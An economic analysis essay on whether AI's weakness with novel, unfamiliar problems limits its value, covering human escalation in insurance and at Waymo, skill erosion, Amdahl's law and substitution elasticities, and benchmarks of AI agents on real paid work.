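*q* is the distance from existing knowledge at which routine workers can no longer answer questions, and η measures how quickly a genius's cost rises with distance. When *q* is 0.25 and η is 2, a genius adds 0.38 at a distance of 0.1, 0.875 at 0.25 and 0.5 at 0.5. Scarce geniuses are therefore most useful just past the point where routine workers fail, and less useful on questions much further away. If AI geniuses become available, human geniuses move to the questions furthest from existing knowledge. In the long run, AI may also displace routine workers completely.

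Advocates of trained skill imagine roughly the reverse, with AI doing the routine work and people serving as the geniuses. By the same reasoning, people would then get the cases just outside what the AI's training covers. But companies rarely have a manager who knows exactly where each case falls relative to that training, so the AI system itself usually has to recognize when it needs help.

### How much work escalation leaves for people

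Suppose that 40 of an insurer's 1,000 claims are unfamiliar to its AI system. The system flags 90 percent of these, or 36, and mistakenly flags 5 percent of the other 960, or 48. People therefore receive 84 claims, and 4 unfamiliar ones go unflagged.

If each of the 84 claims takes three times as long as an ordinary claim used to, people do as much work as 252 ordinary claims required. That is about 25 percent of the original work, even though only 4 percent of claims are unfamiliar. More than half of that time goes to false alarms. If the adjusters could handle false alarms in the usual time, they would do about 16 percent of the original work.

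The insurer can make the system more cautious or less:

| Unfamiliar claims flagged | Familiar claims flagged | Claims sent to people | Unfamiliar claims missed | Human work left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1% | 30 | 20 | 9% |
| 90% | 1% | 46 | 4 | 14% |
| 90% | 5% | 84 | 4 | 25% |
| 99% | 20% | 232 | 0.4 | 69% |

Moving from the third row to the fourth prevents 3.6 missed claims but adds as much work as 443 ordinary claims, or 123 per missed claim prevented. If an ordinary claim takes half an hour, the extra caution is worthwhile only when a missed claim costs more than paying for about 61 hours of work. An insurer might use the third row for broken windows and the fourth for collapsed buildings.

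The second row shows that a system can save a lot of human work by getting better at recognizing familiar claims, without solving any more unfamiliar ones. How much the remaining human work limits the company's total output depends on how easily the company can do without that work.

Real systems may escalate much more. Wong reports that IKEA's chatbot, Billie, was resolving about 47 percent of customers' inquiries within two years of its introduction in 2021. IKEA retrained 8,500 call-center workers as remote design consultants. The chatbot was much weaker than today's models, but the case shows that a company can save a lot of labor even by automating only about half of a task.

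### Waymo's remote assistants

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, uses escalation on a large scale. When a car's software has low confidence in what to do, it can send a question to a remote assistant, who looks through the car's cameras and answers or suggests a path. The assistant does not steer, and the software remains responsible for driving safely.

In February 2026, Waymo told a US senator that about 70 human assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars, although not all the cars are on the road at once. By Waymo's own comparison, its cars had about 90 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers over 127 million miles up to September 2025. This supports the view that trained skill and a little human help can do a job that once seemed to require constant adaptation.

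Automated systems that rely on people for help can run into trouble when many requests arrive at once, as Waymo's cars did during a power failure in San Francisco on December 20, 2025. The cars normally treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but some requested confirmation from a human assistant. They crossed more than 7,000 dead lights that day, according to Waymo, but the requests created a backlog. Some cars stopped in the road and added to the traffic jams, and the company suspended its service.

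A dead traffic light is a familiar problem and not a very difficult one, and most of the cars got past it. But many cars met it at the same time, so the normal number of assistants was too small. If 70 assistants each take a minute per request, they can easily handle the few requests that usually come in. If 1,000 cars request help at the same moment, the last one waits about 14 minutes, and stopping for that long on a busy street is no longer a safe default.

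Companies usually hire enough experts for an average day, but the cases that need experts may arrive all at once. A new tax, a flood or a change in a supplier's software could make thousands of cases unfamiliar to the AI system overnight. Companies could keep extra people on call, but this reduces the savings from automation. They could also retrain the system on the experts' first few hundred answers, so that people don't have to give the same answer thousands of times.

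### Cases the system does not notice

Escalation also fails when the system is confident and wrong. Against the ring attack, KataGo's estimated chance of winning often stayed high until it was about to lose, so a rule that called a human expert whenever that estimate fell below 90 percent would have called too late. Similarly, if an invoice system has no record of an agreement to pay half immediately, nothing triggers escalation before it pays the full amount.

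Waymo has also had failures of this kind. By December 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, had reported about 20 cases in which the company's cars illegally passed stopped school buses, including some after a software update meant to fix the problem. Waymo recalled the software in more than 3,000 cars. Every American driver learns to stop for school buses, so these cases look like gaps in trained skill rather than problems that required fluid intelligence. But they were as dangerous to the company as unfamiliar cases that nobody flagged.

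A company could have a second AI system check the first. Catalini and colleagues warn that this can create false confidence, because the two systems may have the same blind spots. Suppose the first system makes 100 mistakes and the second normally catches 90 percent. If their blind spots are unrelated, 10 mistakes remain. If 60 of the mistakes come from a shared blind spot, the second system catches 36 of the other 40, and 64 remain. A checker would help more if it were trained on different data or used a different kind of evidence, such as a visit to the house.

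An adjuster who finds that most flagged claims are ordinary may start to approve them without much thought and miss the unusual ones. Adding a person therefore does not guarantee that the person will use fluid intelligence on a given case.

### Experts who lose practice

If AI does the ordinary work, people may gradually lose the skill they need for the rest. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported some evidence of this in 2025, from four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors detect growths in the colon. Before the clinics introduced AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 percent of examinations. Afterwards, the rate was 22.4 percent in examinations they did without AI. The study was observational, so differences between patients or a heavier workload may explain part of the decline.

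The insurer's experts might at first get more practice with unfamiliar claims. If a quarter as many adjusters share the 36 that the system flags, each of them sees 3.6 times as many as before. But they see far fewer ordinary claims, and seeing those may be how they learned what a normal claim looks like.

Beginners are likely to lose more than experts. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* (2026) argues that today's gains from AI come mainly from experts who developed their judgment without it, and that companies now hire fewer of the junior workers who would replace them. Catalini and colleagues call this the "Missing Junior Loop". They also describe a "Codifier's Curse", in which experts who record what they know help train the systems that replace them.

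That second process is partly good news for advocates of trained skill. Each case an expert solves can extend training coverage, so a company may need fewer experts by the time its current ones retire. But coverage may grow more slowly than expertise disappears, or nobody may be left who can handle a new kind of problem. Simulated practice could help, and Catalini and colleagues expect AI to make it cheap enough for people to master a field faster than they do now.

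Battu (2026), in *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity*, models how long-term AI use could erode people's ability to handle unfamiliar problems. In the model, people maintain this ability by exploring, which includes diagnosing problems themselves and testing alternatives. If AI gives them the answer first, they explore less and the ability declines. With his illustrative numbers, it eventually collapses if AI use stays above about 58 percent of its maximum. It may not recover even if people stop using AI, because rebuilding it requires some remaining ability and people to learn from.

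Battu did not fit these numbers to data, and a profession would have to lose nearly all of its skill before the loss became permanent. In his example, the ability starts at about 95 percent of its maximum and would recover by itself unless it had fallen below about 5 percent. The model gives the opposite result if AI encourages people to explore, for instance by asking a doctor for her own diagnosis before showing its answer.

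The insurer could protect its adjusters' skills by giving junior staff 50 randomly chosen claims out of every 1,000, beyond those the system flags. At the usual speed, this would add work equal to 5 percent of the original workload. It would also help reveal what the system misses, though slowly. With 4 missed claims among the 916 that the system didn't flag, junior staff would come across one for about every 4,600 claims the insurer receives.

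## How a small share of novel work can limit total output

If AI does 95 percent of the work on a project almost instantly but people still need their usual time for the other 5 percent, the project can't finish until they do. Work on unfamiliar problems could limit a whole economy's output in the same way. But an economy is more flexible than a project, because it can produce more of whatever has become cheap, and people whose old work AI now does can help with what is left. How much a small share of novel work limits output therefore depends on how well other work can substitute for it and how many people can do the novel work.

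### A single project

In 1967, the computer designer Gene Amdahl described how much faster a program runs when many processors share part of the work. If *p* is the share of the original running time that they can divide among themselves, and that part runs *N* times faster, the whole program runs faster by a factor of:

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*N*)

Suppose an insurer needs 100 days to build a new claims system. Five of those days go to problems that nobody has a method for, and AI does the other 95 days' work 100 times faster. The project then takes 5.95 days, which is about 17 times faster. Even infinitely fast AI could not make it more than 20 times faster. Doubling the AI's speed would save less than half a day, while halving the novel part would save about two and a half days.

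*The Novelty Bottleneck*, a preprint that Jacky Liang wrote with the help of the AI model Claude, applies this reasoning to people who direct AI agents. Liang treats a task as a series of *E* small decisions. The *novelty fraction*, ν, is the share in which the agent can't reliably predict what the person wants. The person has to do four things:

- tell the agent what she wants in the novel decisions
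- check its output
- correct its errors
- divide the task into pieces that it can handle

Each of these takes effort in proportion to the number of decisions, so her total effort is:

*H* = (ν + *c*<sub>v</sub> + *c*<sub>c</sub> + *c*<sub>d</sub>) × *E*

The three *c*'s stand for the effort per decision of checking, correcting and dividing. A better agent makes the sum in brackets smaller, but a task twice as large still takes the person twice the effort, unless the agent brings all four terms to zero. In that case, the person's effort no longer depends on the size of the task.

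Liang acknowledges that this result is mostly built into the assumptions, and calls the derivation "essentially bookkeeping". There are five assumptions:

| Assumption | If it is false |
| --- | --- |
| Decisions are independent | One general instruction could settle many smaller decisions |
| Each decision is either novel or routine, and the novel fraction is constant | The agent would guess some novel decisions correctly, but the person would still have to help with a share of them |
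| People have to inspect the output | Automatic tests or formal proofs could make checking almost free |
| The person already knows what she wants | She would have to react to drafts, which keeps her involved throughout |
| The agent does not learn during the task | The novel fraction could shrink as the task goes on |

The preprint also includes simulations in which effort grew almost exactly in proportion to task size. This result was almost inevitable, because each simulated decision had the same fixed probability of being novel and the program added up the effort for all of them. The simulations illustrate the model but are not evidence about real projects.

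The figures show that the effort of saying what she wants is the hardest part for a person to remove. With 30 percent of decisions novel, an ordinary agent left her with 0.84 units of effort per decision. A much more accurate agent that caught most of its own errors reduced this to 0.36, of which 0.30 was spent saying what she wanted.

An agent with strong fluid intelligence might not reduce that 0.30 by much. Even a brilliant new employee would have to ask about an arrangement like the half-paid invoice or work it out from old invoices. The model therefore supports the skeptic less than it seems to, because part of its bottleneck would remain even if AI could solve every unfamiliar problem.

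Human effort can also grow in proportion to task size and still be small. Suppose a person checks an agent's work often enough that the agent has at least an 80 percent chance of making no errors between checks. If the agent gets each step right 99 percent of the time, she has to check every 22 steps, or about 450 times in a project of 10,000 steps. At 99.9 percent, she has to check only about 45 times, so checking becomes an occasional task rather than a full-time job. At either level of reliability, the number of checks grows in proportion to the number of steps.

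Liang identifies learning within a task as the point where the model is most likely to fail. If the chance that a decision is novel is inversely proportional to the number of decisions already made, a task with 1,000 decisions requires about 7 instructions from the person, and one with 10,000 requires about 10. If the chance stays at 5 percent, the same tasks require 50 and 500. In March 2026, Liang wrote that no existing system learned in this way. Agents that later improved over repeated attempts at unfamiliar text games came closer, but those tests did not measure how quickly an agent's need for instructions falls during one long project.

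Coordination between people can also slow a project down. In Liang's model of a team with 5,000 decisions to make, agents that cut the effort per decision to a tenth reduce the best team size from 100 people to 18, but shorten the project by only about 45 percent. Each person now produces much more work, which the others have to combine with their own. The size of this effect depends entirely on coordination costs that Liang chose for illustration.

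### From one project to the economy

Amdahl's law assumes that the amount of work is fixed. The computer scientist John Gustafson replied in 1988 that people with faster computers tend to take on bigger problems. An economy can similarly make more of what AI does well. The benefit depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily more of one input makes up for less of another. It is 0 for left and right shoes, since extra left shoes are useless without right ones. When the elasticity is below 1, the scarce input, which economists call a *bottleneck*, limits total output however plentiful the other becomes.

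They often describe production with a formula in which the elasticity, σ, is constant. Let *n* and *r* be the amounts of novel and routine work compared with today, and *s* the share of today's costs that goes to novel work. Output compared with today is then:

(*s* × *n*<sup>(σ − 1)/σ</sup> + (1 − *s*) × *r*<sup>(σ − 1)/σ</sup>)<sup>σ/(σ − 1)</sup>

With an elasticity of 0.5, this becomes much simpler:

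1 / (*s*/*n* + (1 − *s*)/*r*)

Suppose people do all the work today, 5 percent of it is novel, and AI then produces 100 times as much routine work without any labor. If the displaced workers do nothing else, *n* stays at 1 and output rises to 1 / (0.05 + 0.0095), or about 17 times today's level. The insurer's project sped up by the same factor, because this formula matches Amdahl's at an elasticity of 0.5. If all the displaced workers move to the novel tasks and do them as well as the people already there, novel work increases 20-fold and output rises to about 83 times today's level.

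| Elasticity | Output if no displaced workers move | Output if all of them move |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 1.4 times | 28 times |
| 0.3 | 3.6 times | 62 times |
| 0.5 | 17 times | 83 times |
| 0.75 | 61 times | 90 times |
| 1 | 79 times | 92 times |

Output depends heavily on the elasticity if no workers move to the remaining tasks, but it rises at least 28-fold in every row of the table if they all do. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation could affect growth, allows for both extremes. It treats free movement of workers as a relatively aggressive assumption about AI's economic impact, because the remaining tasks then limit growth least.

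The skeptic in the online exchange doubted that people freed from other jobs could be reassigned to the problems that need them. Under the formula, with an elasticity of 0.5, output rises 37-fold instead of 83-fold if only one in ten displaced workers can do novel tasks. Most people can solve some kinds of unfamiliar problem, but a former truck driver may know too little tax law to help with an unprecedented tax case. An AI system with good crystallized skill could supply much of the missing knowledge, which would make it easier for workers to move to novel tasks.

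The gain in output also depends on how much work is novel. If no workers move and the elasticity is 0.5, output rises about 67-fold when 0.5 percent of work is novel and 9-fold when 10 percent is. Both shares fall within the wide range consistent with surveys of workers. But the formula uses shares of cost, which may be much larger than shares of hours.

A bottleneck also takes a growing share of income. In the case where output rises 17-fold and nobody moves, novel work goes from 5 percent of spending to 84 percent, compared with only 21 percent if everyone moves. Economists call this pattern Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who noticed that live music and other services become relatively expensive as manufacturing gets more productive.

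### What the elasticity might be

Nobody has measured the elasticity between novel and routine work. The closest evidence concerns capital and labor. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses 0.3 for the elasticity between tasks. It cites a review of many studies that puts the elasticity between capital and labor at about 0.3, and individual studies that find 0.4 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti argue that the elasticity between tasks should be lower than these estimates because companies can also respond to expensive labor by automating more tasks.

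They find further support in the share of income that goes to computers in American private business, which fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3 percent even as computing power became vastly cheaper and more plentiful. If computing could easily replace other inputs, companies would have bought enough more of it to raise that share.

These figures may still be a poor guide to unfamiliar problems, because the elasticity depends on how those problems arise. It is close to zero when they are steps that every product has to pass through, and much higher when they arrive as separate cases. When an insurer gets a baffling claim, it can pay all its other customers while an adjuster works on that one. The delay holds up little besides that claim, so familiar claims are a good substitute for novel ones in the insurer's total output. But if engineers building a bridge meet an unfamiliar soil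 problem under one pillar, nobody can use the rest of the bridge until they solve it.

How work is arranged is therefore as important as how much of it is novel. A company can sometimes turn a step into a separate case, for example by redesigning a product to avoid an untested part. *The Novelty Bottleneck* similarly recommends that people who use AI agents separate a small novel core from the routine work around it.

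### Weak links

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes the disagreement over how much AI will raise growth largely to *weak links*, tasks that limit output however well people or machines do the others. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) describes the standard example, the space shuttle Challenger. A rubber seal failed in 1986 and destroyed the vehicle, and better engines would not have helped.

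In a 2019 model, the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones showed that a few hard tasks could restrain growth even if AI did everything else very well. But growth could become explosive if AI took over every task in producing both goods and ideas. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Charles Jones points out that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, yet people are not 100 million times more productive. A computer can invert a matrix quickly, but someone still has to decide which matrix to invert.

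The example is good evidence that extreme progress at a few tasks doesn't necessarily transform an economy. It's weaker evidence about AI that can do most tasks, because computers in 1990 that were fast at arithmetic still couldn't compose a letter to a policyholder. Jones accepts that growth could accelerate considerably, but only after machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links.

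Jones and Tonetti calculate what happens if AI becomes infinitely productive at one group of tasks while people produce as much as before in all the others. If *s* is that group's share of GDP, output rises by a factor of:

(1 / (1 − *s*))<sup>σ/(1 − σ)</sup>

Software makes up about 2 percent of US GDP, so unlimited software would raise GDP by only about 2 percent at an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, and by less than 1 percent at 0.3. Work that could be done remotely with a computer makes up a third of GDP, by one estimate. Infinite productivity in that work would raise output by a little under 20 percent at an elasticity of 0.3 and by 50 percent at 0.5, and would more than triple it at 0.75.

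These results assume that workers whose tasks are automated do not move to other tasks. If AI does 95 percent of all tasks without limit, the formula gives only a 3.6-fold increase in output at an elasticity of 0.3. Elsewhere in the paper, Jones and Tonetti let workers concentrate on the tasks that machines cannot do. If people initially did every task and all tasks are equally hard for them, the exponent becomes 1/(1 − σ), and output rises about 72-fold. The smaller figures are still useful for showing how weak links work.

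Jones and Tonetti also estimate that machines did 33 percent of tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023, while labor's share of income fell only from 65 to 58 percent. If companies had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but machines had kept improving at the old ones, at least 87 percent of later productivity growth would not have happened. This is an impressive argument for the importance of the remaining tasks, but the data are poor. Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT estimate which tasks machines did in each year, and halving its estimated pace of automation removes nearly all of machines' measured advantage over people.

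Two simulations of future growth assume different rates of machine improvement, and both let automation speed up research. If machines keep improving at the historical rate for the whole private sector, income per person in 2060 is only 13 percent higher than it would be with constant growth. If all machines improve as quickly as those in the computer industry, growth approaches 10 percent a year by 2040. In the slower simulation, income follows nearly the same path for 75 years even if machines can never do 3 percent of tasks. During that time, income depends much more on how quickly AI takes over the other 97 percent.

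Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) rejects even the faster simulation as too slow. It expects growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, mainly because it expects automation sooner.

This does not establish that novelty is the weak link. Jones and Tonetti list examples of work that people may keep doing for decades: comforting a confused patient with dementia, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten classroom, negotiating a delicate business deal and playing professional sports. The deal may involve problems that nobody has a method for solving. The other examples depend mainly on having a human body, having trained hands or being done by a person, so an AI system with excellent fluid intelligence but no body would leave most of these weak links in place.

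### Work that growth can do without

Some of the work that AI can't do may not limit growth. The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo, who is on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, argues this in *We Won’t be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025). He calls work a *bottleneck* if output cannot keep growing unless the amount of that work also grows or its value rises without limit. Other work is *supplementary*, or "accessory" in his July 2025 draft. He suggests that work in areas such as energy, logistics, science and decision-making might be a bottleneck, while work in areas such as crafts, hospitality, customer support and the courts might be supplementary.

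Unfamiliar problems occur both in work that limits economic growth and in work that doesn't. A chef may invent a completely new dish, but the economy can keep growing without more inventive chefs. An unprecedented power grid failure, however, can hold back production in many industries until someone works out how to fix it. An estimate of the share of work that is novel would overstate how much novelty limits growth if it counted both kinds.

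Restrepo concludes that AI will eventually do all bottleneck work. Output then grows as fast as computing power. People's share of income falls towards zero, but their wages stay positive because their work frees computing power for other uses. However, Restrepo assumes that some finite amount of computing can do every kind of work. This assumption rules out a permanent novelty bottleneck, so his conclusion is not evidence about whether one exists.

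Restrepo defends the assumption by arguing that enough computing can make up for any deficit in quality, such as an AI therapist's lack of a human touch. He may be right about therapy, but the Go program KataGo is a small-scale counterexample. Even a billion search steps did not always make up for what it had failed to learn. The skeptic could accept all of Restrepo's mathematics and reply that some problems require infinite computing until someone invents a different kind of AI.

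In the model, people who can do the last bottleneck tasks become very valuable while AI still can't do them, because everything else has become plentiful. Their wages then drop suddenly when AI learns the last of these tasks. If that task requires fluid intelligence, good problem-solvers could earn a lot for a time, and the size of their earnings would show how strongly the need for novel work was limiting output.

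### Whether the hardest tasks have an upper limit

Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh rank tasks by complexity. *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (Kording and Marinescu, 2025) explains that in this setup, machines do all tasks up to some level of complexity and people do the rest, with the level rising as technology improves. If there is a most complex task, then with steady progress machines will eventually do it, leaving no tasks for people. If there isn't, people will always keep some tasks, and the outcome depends on how quickly their share shrinks.

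Suppose, for example, that the share of work above complexity level *x* is 1/*x*. Machines that reach level 20 leave people 5 percent of the work, and machines that reach level 40 leave 2.5 percent. If complexity has no upper limit, people never run out of work, but machines must reach twice the level each time to halve people's share. If instead no work is more complex than level 50, people's share falls to zero when machines reach that level.

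However, complex tasks are not always novel, and simple ones can be, as the ring attack was for KataGo. If AI fails on unfamiliar problems even when they are simple, its failures are scattered throughout the complexity ranking, and it would not eliminate them in order as it learned to do more complex tasks. Knowing the upper limit on complexity would then not help much in predicting when the last novel task disappears.

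### Why bottlenecks attract investment

The tasks that limit output are also the most profitable ones to automate. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments for very fast growth, points out that when tasks can't easily replace one another, automating the last ones is worth much more than automating the first. Suppose the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, and machines can do their share of the work without limit while people concentrate on the rest. Automating the first 1 percent of tasks then raises output by about 2 percent, but output rises by 56 percent when people's share falls from 5 percent to 4 percent.

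*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about data, using a model in which machines improve at a task as companies collect data from it. When tasks are poor substitutes for one another, a bottleneck restricts output more, which also gives companies a reason to remove it. They put more capital into the tasks with the least data, and automation can eventually become complete. If tasks substitute easily for one another, companies may keep investing where machines already do well, and automation can stall.

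The incentive helps only if money can buy what the AI lacks. An insurer could pay adjusters to record how they handle rare claims, but no company can collect data on a problem that has never occurred. To automate work on such problems, developers would have to build AI with better fluid intelligence, and nobody knows how much that would cost.

### Physical limits

Körding and Marinescu, a neuroscientist and a labor economist at the University of Pennsylvania, think that physical work will limit output before any shortage of intelligence does. They divide production into an intelligence sector, which covers everything people can do remotely, and a physical sector. They assume that the two sectors complement each other, with the same elasticity of substitution as capital and labor in manufacturing. As AI improves, its benefits level off, which they call *intelligence saturation*. Their later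 article, *The key detail everyone’s getting wrong about AI and the economy*, compares this to a baseball player who becomes infinitely smart but still can't hit a ball that is out of reach.

Physical equipment improves much more slowly than AI. Kording and Marinescu report that the average price of an industrial robot fell from more than $100,000 in 1995 to about $20,000 in 2025, while the price of having AI do a given task halves about every six months. At that rate, the price of an AI task falls by 80% in about 14 months, a drop that took 30 years for robots. Manufacturing construction projects worth over $100 million take more than two years on average, and new medicines must go through human trials.

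The same formula, with three kinds of work, shows how this affects the value of fluid intelligence. Suppose that 40 percent of work is physical, 5 percent is novel mental work and 55 percent is familiar mental work. The elasticity is 0.5, and no workers move. AI multiplies familiar mental work by 100, and in the last column it does the same for novel work:

| Physical work | Output if AI does only familiar mental work | Output if AI does novel mental work too |
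| --- | --- | --- |
| Same as today | 2.2 times | 2.5 times |
| 10 times as much | 10 times | 22 times |
| 100 times as much | 17 times | 100 times |

Fluid intelligence adds only about 12 percent to output if the amount of physical work stays the same, but it raises output almost sixfold if robots multiply physical work by 100. Novel work therefore becomes the main limit on output only after companies have overcome the limit on physical work.

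But the two limits may not be independent. A reader of Körding and Marinescu's article objected that AI could quickly increase its influence on the physical world by designing robots and the factories to build them. If designing those robots involves many new problems, AI's lack of fluid intelligence would make the physical limit last longer. If the design work mostly takes known engineering and a lot of testing, trained skill could be enough.

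The evidence that intelligence saturates is also less specific than the theory. Kording and Marinescu point out that computers and communications technology added at most about 1 percentage point to annual growth, at their peak in the 1990s and 2000s. That suggests something limited the benefits of cheap computing, but it could equally have been a shortage of physical equipment or the many mental tasks that computers couldn't do at the time.

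### Whether a bottleneck prevents transformation

With an elasticity below 1, a fixed amount of novel work puts a ceiling on output, but the ceiling can be very high. A 17-fold increase over 30 years would mean growth of almost 10 percent a year, compared with about 3 percent for the world economy now. Even the 3.6-fold increase at an elasticity of 0.3 would mean more than 4 percent a year. In both cases AI would do 95 percent of the work, which meets the task-based definition of transformative, though people might still have a part in every job.

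A less favorable combination could keep growth ordinary. If 20 percent of work is novel, the elasticity is 0.3 and no displaced workers move into novel work, output only doubles, which over 30 years is growth of about 2.3 percent a year. If they can all move, output rises about tenfold. To argue that novelty prevents an economic transformation, a skeptic therefore has to show that novel work is a substantial share of costs, that other work cannot replace it and that few people can be added to it.

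A bottleneck restricts growth more in the long run than in the first few decades. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a paper on AI and research, describes a model in which growth can become explosive despite bottlenecks if AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough. Jones and Tonetti find that if AI can never do some tasks, growth eventually slows to the rate at which people get better at them, which they assume is 0.5 percent a year. An economy could therefore become 17 times richer within a generation and then grow more slowly than it does today.

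## How AI systems perform on paid work

AI performance varies widely across the tests closest to real jobs. In July 2026, the best AI agent tested on whole freelance projects completed about one in six well enough for a paying client. On shorter tasks that professionals had written, experts in early 2026 rated the best model's work at least as good as a professional's 74 percent of the time. Most failures that researchers have described involve ordinary faults, such as missing files and unchecked mistakes, rather than problems for which nobody has a method.

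### Whole freelance projects

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index from 240 real projects, most of which they bought from freelancers on Upwork. The projects range from product design and architecture to video and data analysis (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, *Remote Labor Index*, 2025). The average project had taken a freelancer 28.9 hours and cost $633.

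An agent receives the client's brief and files and must deliver the finished work. Three people compare its work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether it meets the brief equally well and a reasonable client would accept it. The *automation rate* is the share of projects that pass.

| Agent | Projects passed | Automation rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Manus, the best at launch in October 2025 | 6 | 2.5% |
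| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 38 | 15.8% |

The last three results come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, reports a score of 16.1 percent for Fable 5 in July 2026, but this is an early figure from before evaluators had judged all 240 projects. With so few projects, chance alone could move Fable 5's score by almost 5 percentage points either way.

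Better working conditions explain some of the improvement. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that the first agents had one hour per project and little of the relevant software, while the latest had up to 24 hours and more than 30 professional applications. A second AI agent also critiqued each piece of work until it approved the work or the budget ran out. However, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 worked under nearly the same conditions, but Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project instead of $50 because it costs more to run. Most of the difference between their scores therefore probably comes from the models.

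An agent that succeeds on 15.8 percent of projects may not save a client much money. If Fable 5 spent its whole budget on every project, each acceptable result would cost about $950, more than the average freelancer charged. The client would also have to inspect and reject about five failures for every success. A client who knew which projects suited the agent could pay much less per acceptable result. But those projects may be worth less than average. The six that Manus completed in 2025 made up 2.5 percent of the projects but only 1.2 percent of their total value.

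### Tasks that professionals set

OpenAI's test, *GDPval*, covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks based on their own work. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment company prepares a price quote as a spreadsheet. Other experts compare the model's work with a professional's and judge which is better or call a tie.

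At launch in September 2025, the best model won or tied on about 48 percent of tasks. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74 percent, with 60 percent wins and 14 percent ties.

Later models have improved further, but the newer results compare models with each other and don't show how often they match a professional. Artificial Analysis (2026), which runs its own version of the test, rated Claude Fable 5.1 above Fable 5 by 130 points on the Elo scale used to rank chess players. By the usual formula, judges would prefer Fable 5.1's work to Fable 5's about 68 percent of the time. OpenAI has also made a second, internal version of the test with longer projects. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher on it than its predecessor.

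The research institute Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65 percent of the requirements Epoch would apply to an employee. Epoch would still have rejected or revised their work on every task. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six newer or competing models met the standard either.

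A model can score 65 percent and still almost never produce usable work. If a task has ten requirements and the model has an independent 65 percent chance of meeting each, it will meet all ten only about 1 percent of the time. At 95 percent, it will meet all ten about 60 percent of the time. As models improve, an employer could therefore see almost no usable work for years and then a lot of it quite suddenly.

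Epoch's average also excludes a simple charting task, which Hong and colleagues removed because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step. If researchers keep removing tasks that AI has learned, the average will understate how much work AI has taken over.

### Why the scores differ so much

Brand and Burnham compared the Remote Labor Index and GDPval with a third test, APEX-Agents, which covers investment banking, consulting and corporate law.

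| | Remote Labor Index | GDPval | APEX-Agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Usual output | Images, video, audio, 3D models | Documents and spreadsheets | Written answers |
| Average time for a person | 29 hours | 7 hours | 2 hours |
| Information supplied | Only what the task needs | Only what the task needs | Many irrelevant files too |
| Judge | People | People | AI model with a checklist |
| Best score, February 2026 | 4% | 74% | 30% |

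The type of output probably explains much of the difference between results on the Remote Labor Index and GDPval. Language models learned from text and are weaker at images, sound and three-dimensional shapes. The Remote Labor Index contains a lot of such work because evaluators must be able to inspect the results in a web browser. It excludes some work that suits AI better, such as programming the back end of a website, which users don't see. But it also excludes projects that require teamwork or conversation with the client, which could be harder for AI.

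Task length cannot explain the whole ranking. APEX-Agents has the shortest tasks, yet models did much worse on it than on GDPval. One reason may be that its tasks include irrelevant files, so an agent has to work out which documents matter. Another possible reason is that its tasks were adjusted to be difficult for models, so its score may be a poor guide to how models do on a banker's ordinary work.

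Within the Remote Labor Index, models did no worse on projects that took people longer. The Center for AI Safety points out that models can finish some digital art or code in minutes that would take a person hours, but they struggle to transcribe music, which a skilled musician can do quickly. The Center therefore decided not to use *time horizons* for this test. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, uses time horizons mainly for software work. The measure works well where longer tasks are harder for AI, as they usually are in programming.

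### Whether novelty causes the failures

Mazeika and colleagues analyzed about 400 evaluations from 2025 to find out why agents failed. Evaluators described poor quality in 45.6 percent of the agents' work, incomplete work in 35.7 percent, corrupted or unusable files in 17.6 percent, and inconsistencies in 14.8 percent. Some work had several of these faults. One agent delivered an 8-second video when the client wanted 8 minutes, and others drew a house that looked different from one view to the next.

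None of these categories requires the project to have been new. The freelancers had completed an average of 89 earlier jobs on Upwork, so most presumably had a method for the work they sold. The client who wanted her engagement ring redrawn with a different cut of stone was asking for a new combination of familiar parts, since a 3D designer knows how to build a ring, shape the stone and render gold.

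A design project that is routine for a human designer could still fall outside a model's training, because people publish millions of finished images but few step-by-step records of how they made them with design software. If a model fails for this reason, more practice with the software might fix the problem, as it would for an apprentice. But "poor quality" is a broad category, and some of the failures in it could still reflect a lack of fluid intelligence.

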